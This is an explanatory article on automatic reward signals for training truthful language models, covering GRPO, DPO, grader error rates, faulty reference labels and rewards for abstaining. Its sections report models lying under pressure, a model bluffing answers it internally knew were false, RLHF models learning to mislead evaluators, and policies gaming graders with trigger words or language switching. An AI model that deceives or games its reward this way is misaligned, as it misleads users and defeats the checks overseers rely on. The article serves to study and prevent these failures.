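# Automatic reward signals for training truthful language models

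## Truthfulness, honesty and the reward signal in training

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection, then to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. An automatic reward signal is a reward that a program computes without a person judging the answer. If the reward tracks truth, the model should produce fewer hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact.

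### Truthfulness, honesty and factual accuracy

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define the main terms by what has to match what. For any statement S:

- a truthful system states S only if S is true;
- an honest system states S only if it believes S.

They also call a system "undeluded" if it believes only true things, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. In practice, all three properties are matters of degree, because anyone who makes many statements will occasionally be wrong.

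A model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia is truthful on that question. So is a model that answers "I don't know", because it has stated nothing false. In a separate post, Evans illustrates honesty with the shape of the Earth. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but wrong. If the same system says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes, it is dishonest even though its statement is true.

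A model's factual accuracy on a set of questions is the share it answers correctly. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and invents answers to the other 40, while a second gets 50 right and declines the rest. The first is more accurate. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a truthfulness score that by default subtracts the percentage of false answers from the percentage of correct ones and counts abstentions (declined answers) as zero. The first model scores 20 and the second scores 50.

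A program can compute both of these scores just by comparing the model's statement with a store of correct answers. The store contains no information about what the model believes, so a model that says "Sydney" out of ignorance gets the same score as one that says "Sydney" while representing the right answer internally.

Measuring a model's honesty requires measuring what it believes as well as what it says. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,500 examples to do this. They first put a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false about a fact, such as drafting a press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, treat a consistent answer as the model's belief, and count a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral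 answer with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The exact figures deserve some caution because the models date from early 2025 or before, and "belief" here means only a stable answer given without pressure. Still, the two measures clearly differ, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline in honesty.

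Training can itself create a gap between what a model represents internally and what it says. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward that gave fixed credit for the verdict "derivable" even without a proof. When that credit exceeded the reward the model could expect from attempting the harder, checkable verdict, many runs ended with the model answering "derivable" on puzzles where this was false. On the easier puzzles, a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations) could still recover the right answer, so the model had kept the information but stopped reporting it.

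The gap between truthfulness and honesty may be narrower for ordinary trivia. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) assumes that when a common model gets such a question wrong, it is more likely making something up than reporting a false belief it has learned. The reliance on an assumption here shows how hard it is to observe what a model believes.

Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard to enforce, partly because checking it requires no theory of what a model believes. They also point out that if only honesty is rewarded, a system that gains from saying something false can pass the check by coming to believe it. A system can satisfy the definition of truthfulness by never stating anything, so any usable reward must also give the model some reason to answer.

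### One step of training

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. In one step of reinforcement learning, the policy receives a question and samples answers to it. A grader, which is a program or another model, compares each answer with a stored reference answer or with other evidence and returns a score, which becomes the reward. The procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the higher-scoring answers more probable and the others less probable. This update uses only the scores of the policy's own answers, so the policy never has to be given the correct answer.

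A reward of 1 means little without knowing what the policy usually scores on the question. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network and uses the average of the group instead. It samples G answers to one question, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives answer i the advantage

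$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take eight answers, of which two are correct and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update pushes the correct answers up hard and the wrong ones down gently. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. It follows that GRPO cannot teach a distinction that the reward does not make. (A reward for accuracy alone gives "I don't know" no more than a wrong guess, and so encourages guessing.)

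Some versions, such as Bottman and Oblomkov's, subtract the group average but don't divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov note that dividing changes the point at which their models start bluffing, so such details can determine how a training run ends.

In the original experiment, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question from a pool of about 144,000 mathematics questions. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The training made the correct answer more likely to win a majority vote among many samples, but it did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. One 7-billion-parameter model tested on mathematics is too little evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that, on factual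 questions, a reward can make a model state what it knows more reliably and may do little for facts it never learned.

### The penalty for drifting

Most versions of the objective contain a second term, which holds the policy near the model that training started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence D_KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

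*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The first reason matters more for truthfulness, because every automatic reward measures truth imperfectly. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) warns that a policy trained without a restraint can score highly by exploiting quirks of the reward. This is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

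How much the penalty contributes seems to depend on the setting. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in small experiments training models from scratch, GRPO collapsed without the penalty when the reward came only at the end of an answer, and errors rose as training went on. Those experiments measured the penalty against a recent snapshot of the policy, so the result does not transfer directly to a penalty measured against a fixed starting model. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves out the penalty for simplicity and to save memory.

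### Training on pairs and training by imitation

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no rewards while training runs. It works from a fixed collection of pairs, each holding a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same question x, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

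where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction compares the policy's probability for an answer with the reference model's. The loss falls when the policy raises the preferred answer, relative to where it started, by more than it raises the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get more weight. Because the reference model sits inside the formula, the restraint on drifting is built in.

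DPO uses an automatic truth signal earlier, to build the preference pairs. Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people, used a program to score each biography for truthfulness, and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 296 prompts give 13,320 training pairs, minus any ties. The pairs are easy to produce, but they become outdated as the model changes, because they show the errors of the model that wrote them. GRPO instead samples new answers from the current policy throughout training.

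Supervised fine-tuning is simpler still. The model learns to reproduce given answers word by word, without comparing good attempts with bad ones, and a lower loss does not always mean a more truthful model. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that nearly always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but it incurs a very high loss if the training text phrases the answer any other way. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, most of them wrong, can get a lower loss. These pipelines still regularly use supervised fine-tuning, usually to produce the starting model for GRPO or DPO.

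### Why developers replace human raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the reward indirectly. Raters compare or score answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the policy. This method has two weaknesses for training truthfulness: the cost of the ratings and the habits of the raters.

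Tian and colleagues, citing an earlier study of machine-written biographies, report that a professional takes about nine minutes to check one biography and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000. That is roughly $4 each, the same price given in the original study, *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour. This is affordable for a one-off evaluation, but training requires many more checks. With 64 answers per question, as in DeepSeek's run, checking biographies by hand would cost $256 and take more than nine hours for every question, each time the question came up. A short answer to a trivia question would cost less to check, but the cost would multiply in the same way. Automatic fact-checking reduces the cost to between $0.02 and $0.49 per response for two well-known checkers, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form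 Factuality* (2025).

Raters also respond to tone, a problem that money would not solve. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark the factual errors, and compared these marks with their own careful annotations of a subset. The crowdworkers missed errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the careful annotations found fewer. Overall quality scores from a different group of raters had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Hosking et al. acknowledge that the direction of causation is unclear, since better answers may simply sound more assured. In a related experiment, refusing to answer lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. Training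 on such scores rewards a model for sounding sure and gives it little reward for admitting ignorance.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments. After training, evaluators approved the model's answers 6 percentage points more often, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had picked up habits such as citing evidence selectively or inventing it. The evaluators had only three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so readers with more time would probably have caught more errors. But much commercial rating work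 is similarly hurried, and the people whose judgements were used to build the reward model had no time limit.

### What "without human raters" means

Training without human raters means here that nobody judges the policy's answers during training. It still relies on human work, since people may have written the questions and the reference answers, or the encyclopedia that a checker consults. In the dataset Wen and colleagues used, three to five people working without a time limit settled the correct choice for each question, and a program can reuse that label for millions of answers. An RLHF reward model also runs without a person present, but it falls outside this definition because it predicts how a human rater would judge the answer.

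The main automatic signals differ in what they put in the rater's place.

| Signal | What the program compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled question set | The answer with a stored correct answer | Reference answers and a grader |
| Retrieved documents | Each claim in the answer with a source | A document collection or search engine, and a model that judges support |
| Agreement | The answer with other answers to the same question | Several samples and a test for equivalent meaning |
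| Internal activations | The answer with what a probe reads inside the model | Access to the activations and a trained probe |
| Self-reports | The model's account of its conduct with the conduct itself | A report from the model and a way to check it |

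## Grading answers against a labelled question set

The simplest automatic reward compares the policy's answer with one that somebody has already stored. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its reference answer is "Michio Sugeno". In a training step on this question, the grader would give a reward of 1 to each sampled answer that names Sugeno and 0 to the rest. (OpenAI made SimpleQA to test models, but a training set works the same way.)

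### Where reference answers come from

Each question in SimpleQA took the work of two human annotators. The first wrote a question with a single answer that should not change over time, and linked a web page supporting that answer. The question also had to be one that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong. The second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers agreed.

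Generating questions from a knowledge base costs almost nothing. A database such as Wikidata stores facts in a fixed form (a person, "place of birth", a city), so a template can turn each entry into a question. But any mistakes in the database carry over to the reference answers, and a template can easily produce a question with several right answers. A language model can also read a document and write both the question and the answer. This takes a model call or two per question, but unless someone checks the labels, they are only as accurate as the model.

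Programs can produce exact labels for questions whose answers can be computed. Bottman and Oblomkov generated their logic puzzles in pairs. They took a puzzle whose goal follows from the rules, then made the second puzzle by replacing one condition in one rule so that the goal no longer follows. Similarly, they made buggy programs by changing a correct function in one place and keeping the result if it failed a hidden test. This method can produce a nearly unlimited supply of items at almost no expense, but it doesn't work for facts that can't be computed, such as who won an award in 2010.

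### Four graders on one question

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, published a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. One of its questions asks which university gave David Hibbett his Bachelor of Arts degree, with the reference answer "University of Massachusetts Amherst". Four common graders would treat an answer to it as follows:

- Exact match gives 1 only if the answer and the reference are the same string of characters.
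- Normalised match first puts both into lower case and removes punctuation and articles, then compares them.
- Word overlap computes the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference (precision, P) and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer (recall, R). It combines them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R).
- A language model receives the question, the reference, the answer and a set of written rules. SimpleQA's grader returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

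The last column below gives the mark that the SimpleQA Verified rules call for.

| Answer | Exact | Normalised | Word overlap | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "university of Massachusetts, Amherst" (other formatting) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | correct |
| "UMass Amherst" (other words) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | correct |
| "A public university in Massachusetts" (vague) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | not attempted |
| "Probably the University of Massachusetts Amherst, but I'm not sure" (hedged) | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | correct |
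| "University of Massachusetts Boston" (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | incorrect |

Exact match gives every answer the same mark, so GRPO would get no training signal from this group. Word overlap does worse, because it ranks the last four answers almost backwards. The wrong campus, Boston, shares three of its four words with the reference, while the abbreviation "UMass Amherst" shares only one, so no cut-off can accept the abbreviation and reject the wrong campus. *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, compared graders with human labels on 3,313 list items. Its language-model grader agreed with the human labels 92.8% of the time, more often than a cut-off on word overlap did.

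When a language model does the grading, someone still has to decide what counts as correct. Haas et al. looked for weak spots in the original SimpleQA rules by having the grader mark each response ten times at a high randomness setting, then reading the responses on which its marks disagreed most. Many of these responses were hedged or numerical. Under the revised rules, a hedged answer counts as correct if it settles on one candidate and that candidate is right. An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, so that a model can't gain by listing its guesses.

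The original rules required numerical answers to match the reference to the last significant figure. The grader therefore rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, because the reference was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues instead added an acceptable range to each numerical reference. The range was roughly 1% either way for medium-sized quantities, 5% for very large ones and zero for small counts.

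Some graders give partial credit. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) studied one that runs two prompts, which present the reference and the answer in different orders. Each prompt returns a score of 0, 2 or 4, and the final score is the average divided by 4. The vague answer above would earn half the full reward if it scored 2 on both prompts. Training on that score would reward a policy for being vague when it doesn't know the answer, which the developer may or may not want.

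### The grader's two error rates

Leave abstentions aside and let p be the share of the policy's answers that are true. Let fn be the share of true answers that the grader marks wrong (false negatives) and fp the share of false answers that it marks right (false positives). The grader accepts a fraction 1 − fn of the true answers, which make up p of the total, and a fraction fp of the false ones, which make up 1 − p. The share it marks correct is therefore

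$$q = p(1-fn) + (1-p)\,fp$$

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), for example, people and a language-model grader both marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The grader rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. If the people were right, p is 72.0%, fn is 10.8/72.0 = 15.0% and fp is 0.9/28.0 = 3.2%. The formula then gives q = 62.1%, about ten points below the true accuracy, a gap that can't be inferred from the overall agreement of 88.3%. The grader mostly erred by rejecting answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified.

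The same error rates make a larger share of rewarded answers false when questions are hard. At 72% accuracy, only about 1.4% of rewarded answers are false. If the error rates stayed the same but the policy got only 5% of answers right, q would be 7.3% and about 42% of rewarded answers would be false. Training sets often contain many questions this hard, since the policy learns little from easy ones.

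### Measured error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. When rule-based answer checkers err, they nearly always do so by rejecting correct answers. One audit examined 226,000 answers that such a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The error rate depends heavily on settings that few papers report. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Language models used as graders tend instead to err by accepting wrong answers, though the legal grader above is one exception.

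| Grader | fn | fp | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, competition mathematics | 10.4% | 0% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model, competition mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model, legal questions | 15.0% | 3.2% | *Beyond Case Law* |
| Language model, SimpleQA questions answered by people | about 1.6% | not measured | Wei, Nguyen and colleagues |

The SimpleQA figure comes from a check in which a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 answers wrong, but 15 of those turned out to be right. OpenAI's researchers also read 300 graded model responses and disagreed with two of the grades. These rates are very low, but OpenAI had chosen the questions to be easy to grade. In other studies, graders given the reference answer agree with people slightly more than 90% of the time. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, found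 92.67% agreement on 300 answers, and *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found about 92% on short factual answers.

Errors of this size can reverse a close comparison but not a wide one. In the TruthRL experiments, Wei and colleagues scored the same models with three different language-model graders. The trained model's truthfulness scores were 37.2, 35.6 and 39.7, far above the untrained model's 5.3, 1.9 and 6.5. But one grader ranked the untrained model and a supervised fine-tuned model in the opposite order from the other two graders.

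### Random and systematic errors

For training, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is true. On average a true answer then earns 1 − fn and a false one earns fp, whatever else the answers contain. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - fn - fp$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO a true answer's expected advantage exceeds a false one's by J/√(q(1−q)). While J is above zero, training improves the policy, but more slowly as J falls, and at J = 0.5 it needs roughly twice as many steps as at J = 1. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In the paper's experiments on programming tasks, training also switched from improving the policy to worsening it at J = 0.

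The theory does not account for limits on training time, and in practice random errors also reduce final accuracy somewhat. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, training at J = 0.3 ended at a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Tolerance for errors also varies by model. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

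A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so fn and fp change during training. Suppose a grader accepts any answer that contains the reference. At first it may make few mistakes, because the policy rarely lists ten candidates in one answer. But such answers earn the reward more often, so the policy produces more of them and fp rises.

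Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a perfect grader. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, so they could track true accuracy throughout. With the error-free grader, true accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little harm. In the most extreme case, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Both models still learned, but late. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Similarly, a model trained with a rule that accepts only one date format should mostly learn to use that format.

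False positives affected training differently. When the grader accepted answers that were close to the right number, nearly every answer earned the reward by about step 50, and improvement stopped. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word, still reasoned mostly correctly, and levelled off at 64% accuracy. When the required word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% as the model began writing Python-like code and making up the output.

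Egashira et al. explain the difference by how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether it usually goes with right answers. A common behaviour that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse, while one that goes with right answers only stalls progress. The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. When they halved the range of accepted near-misses by keeping only those on one side of the right number, the grader made fewer errors at the start but training ended worse. Using a perfect grader on every tenth step rescued the stalled runs, but the collapsing runs needed it on every second step.

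These were planted errors on a toy task, though policies have also found such triggers on their own in real language-model graders. A rule-based grader is safer in this respect, but when Wei and colleagues used one in the TruthRL setup, the policy ended up declining most questions.

Better graders have so far produced modest gains. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing a rule-based checker's false negatives raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%, and that another grader, far more accurate than a standard checker on a fixed set of answers, added only 0.8 points when used as the reward. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. This weakens the evidence, because at least one Qwen model improves under almost any reward. Random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared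 with 29.1 for correct rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse. Grading errors may well do more harm when models are trained on factual questions.

### Reference answers that were wrong from the start

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is false. In the SimpleQA check with a third annotator, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues excluded mistakes by the grader and the annotator and found that 2.8% of the 1,000 answers revealed real faults in the data. They estimated the dataset's error rate at around 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that did not specify driving or flying. Others had reputable sources supporting different answers, or had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

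The audit behind SimpleQA Verified found more problems with the reference answers. Haas and colleagues first removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), excluded some sources and rebalanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then compared each reference answer with its original sources and with answers from models that could search the web. They dropped 145 questions (12%), of which 101 had ambiguous or conflicting non-numerical answers and 44 had numerical sources that differed by more than 5%. They also corrected some answers but don't say how many.

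This doesn't mean that 12% of SimpleQA was wrong. An ambiguous question can still have a correct reference answer, and the earlier steps had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Good models are marked wrong when the reference answer is false, so this selection probably raised the share of bad labels. Any developer who filters a training set for difficulty could have the same problem.

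Cleaning the question set raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, although the model itself had not changed. The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. Removing the doubtful questions raised it from 54.0% to 56.5%, and adding acceptable ranges to the numerical reference answers raised it further to 58.4%.

In training, a false reference answer is worse than a random error because it is wrong in the same way each time. The grader rejects every true answer to that question, so fn is 1 and J equals −fp. If the policy never produces the false reference answer, all its answers earn 0 and the question has no effect on training. If it sometimes does, each update makes the policy more likely to give that false answer. The most harmful false labels should therefore be those that match mistakes the policy already makes.

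Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested nearly this case. Earlier work had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong mathematics labels did almost as well as one trained on correct labels. The supposedly wrong labels were answers from the same Qwen model that was then trained on them. Zhu and Kang rechecked them with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a language-model grader, and found that 16.4% were correct. They removed these and trained the model again. It earned far higher rewards during training than a model trained on correct labels, because the wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make, but it finished 8.5 to 10 points lower. The gap grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

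In one of their results, training with random numbers as labels left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This fits the argument less well, because the policy would rarely match random labels, so they should do little harm. Perhaps the rare matches cause the damage, because a single rewarded answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of almost 4.

Zhu and Kang also studied labelling mistakes made by people. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 of the reference queries (62%) were faulty. One author corrected each faulty query and another checked the correction. Across five models, training on the corrected set gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the original. Models trained on the faulty labels with a method designed to compensate for noisy rewards, which assumes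 that errors are random, still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the corrected set.

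## Rewards that allow "I don't know"

A reward based only on correctness gives "I don't know" no higher a score than a false answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is a main reason models still make things up after training meant to stop it.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares a language model to a student in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Guessing is still the better strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, because a date picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and so earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0.

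Whatever a model believes about a question, at least one candidate answer has some chance of being right. That answer has an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

The proof about test scores also applies to training rewards. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to the birthday question and gets one correct guess, five wrong dates and two abstentions. The correct guess has an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven answers, including the abstentions, have about −0.38. Without the correct guess, all eight rewards are equal, so they don't change the model. Abstention always earns the lowest available reward, so its reward can never be above the group average, and training can only make it rarer.

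Kalai and colleagues also explain where the wrong dates come from. A model trained to predict text learns what a birthday looks like, but it can't work out a particular person's birthday from a pattern. They show, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions, even when the text has no errors. Later training could turn those false answers into abstentions, so OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

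Developers also choose between models and methods by their scores on benchmarks, most of which have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer SimpleQA questions twice and abstain when its two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the method. With a point deducted for each wrong answer, the method raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

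### When answering pays

The remedy is to give abstention its own reward. Let a correct answer pay 1, a wrong answer −w and an abstention a. If the policy's answer has a chance p of being right, answering pays p − w(1 − p) on average. This exceeds a when

$$p > \frac{a+w}{1+w}$$

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. With w = 1, it depends on the abstention payment as follows:

| Payment for abstaining (a) | Answer when the chance of being right exceeds |
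|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A developer can also leave abstention at 0 and change the penalty, in which case the threshold is w/(1 + w). A penalty of 1 gives 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3, which is also the value in the *Nature* article.)

Penalizing errors and giving partial credit for abstaining are interchangeable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, deducting 3 points for an error sets the same incentive as deducting nothing and giving 0.75 for abstaining, since one scale is the other shifted and rescaled. Standard GRPO therefore computes identical advantages from both. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, a larger penalty also makes the updates larger.

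The policy does not need p as an input, because GRPO estimates it from the sampled answers. The simplest example is a group of two answers.

### One abstention and one error

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues compare two rewards. The binary reward gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to anything else, so an "I don't know" and a false answer in the same group both get −1. The three-level reward gives +1 to a correct answer, 0 to an abstention and −1 to a false answer.

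| | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-level reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| False answer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Under the binary reward, the group gives no learning signal because both answers receive the same reward. Under the three-level reward, the group's average reward is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so the update makes abstaining more likely and the false answer less likely. If the second answer had been correct, the signs of the advantages would reverse, and abstaining would have an advantage of −1.

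In larger groups, the average three-level reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of false ones, divided by the group size. An abstention earns 0, so it beats the average exactly when false answers outnumber correct ones. This is the same 0.5 threshold, applied to each question separately. With one correct answer, one abstention and six false answers, for example, the abstention has a positive advantage. Wei and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention. In their training runs, though, abstention did become rarer in groups with a correct answer and more common in groups without one.

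### TruthRL's results

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They ran experiments with and without retrieval, which here means giving the model those pages. The main models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, and a larger Llama model graded the answers. In all prompts, they told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

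They compared the two rewards with five other methods. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers. R-Tuning does the same but replaces the reference with "I don't know" for questions that the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model on its own reasoning, keeping a trace that ends in the right answer or, for the questions it always got wrong, in "I don't know". The last two were RLHF and RLKF, an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge.

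The results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieval, in percent, were:

| Method | Correct | False | Declined | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 45.1 | 48.8 | 6.1 | −3.7 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| RLHF | 52.7 | 39.7 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| RLKF | 49.5 | 30.6 | 19.9 | 18.9 |
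| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| GRPO, three-level reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

The binary reward produced the most accurate model, but that model had almost stopped abstaining. Compared with the binary reward, the three-level reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the number of false answers. If the binary model had declined 24% of questions at random, it would have answered about 46% of all questions correctly and 30% falsely, so the abstentions learned with the three-level reward fall mostly on questions that the model would have got wrong.

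The contrast was sharper without retrieval, when the model had to rely on memory. Binary training lowered Llama's truthfulness score from −4.4 to −14.5, because it turned abstentions into wrong guesses faster than it added correct answers. Three-level training raised the score to 22.4. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the binary model gave false answers nearly every time, while the three-level model did so 15.5% of the time and declined to answer the rest.

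The gains held for models from 3 to 70 billion parameters and partly carried over to question sets not used in training. They were largest for weak models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 5.3 to 37.2, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 29.1 to 40.0, so the method may add less to models that already abstain sensibly.

More elaborate rewards did not help. Adding a reward for reasoning quality left truthfulness between 35.6 and 37.0, and rewarding abstention based on stored labels of which questions the model could answer lowered it to 32.7. Training with DPO on fixed preference pairs reached only 6.8. Rebuilding the pairs with the newly trained model raised this to 28.0 by the third round, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth. Sampling fresh answers throughout training seems to matter, probably because which questions the model can answer changes as it learns.

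### Changing the payment for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also trained the same model with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The last three columns below give each model's score when a declined question counts as −0.5, 0 or 0.5.

| Payment in training | Correct | False | Declined | Score at −0.5 | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
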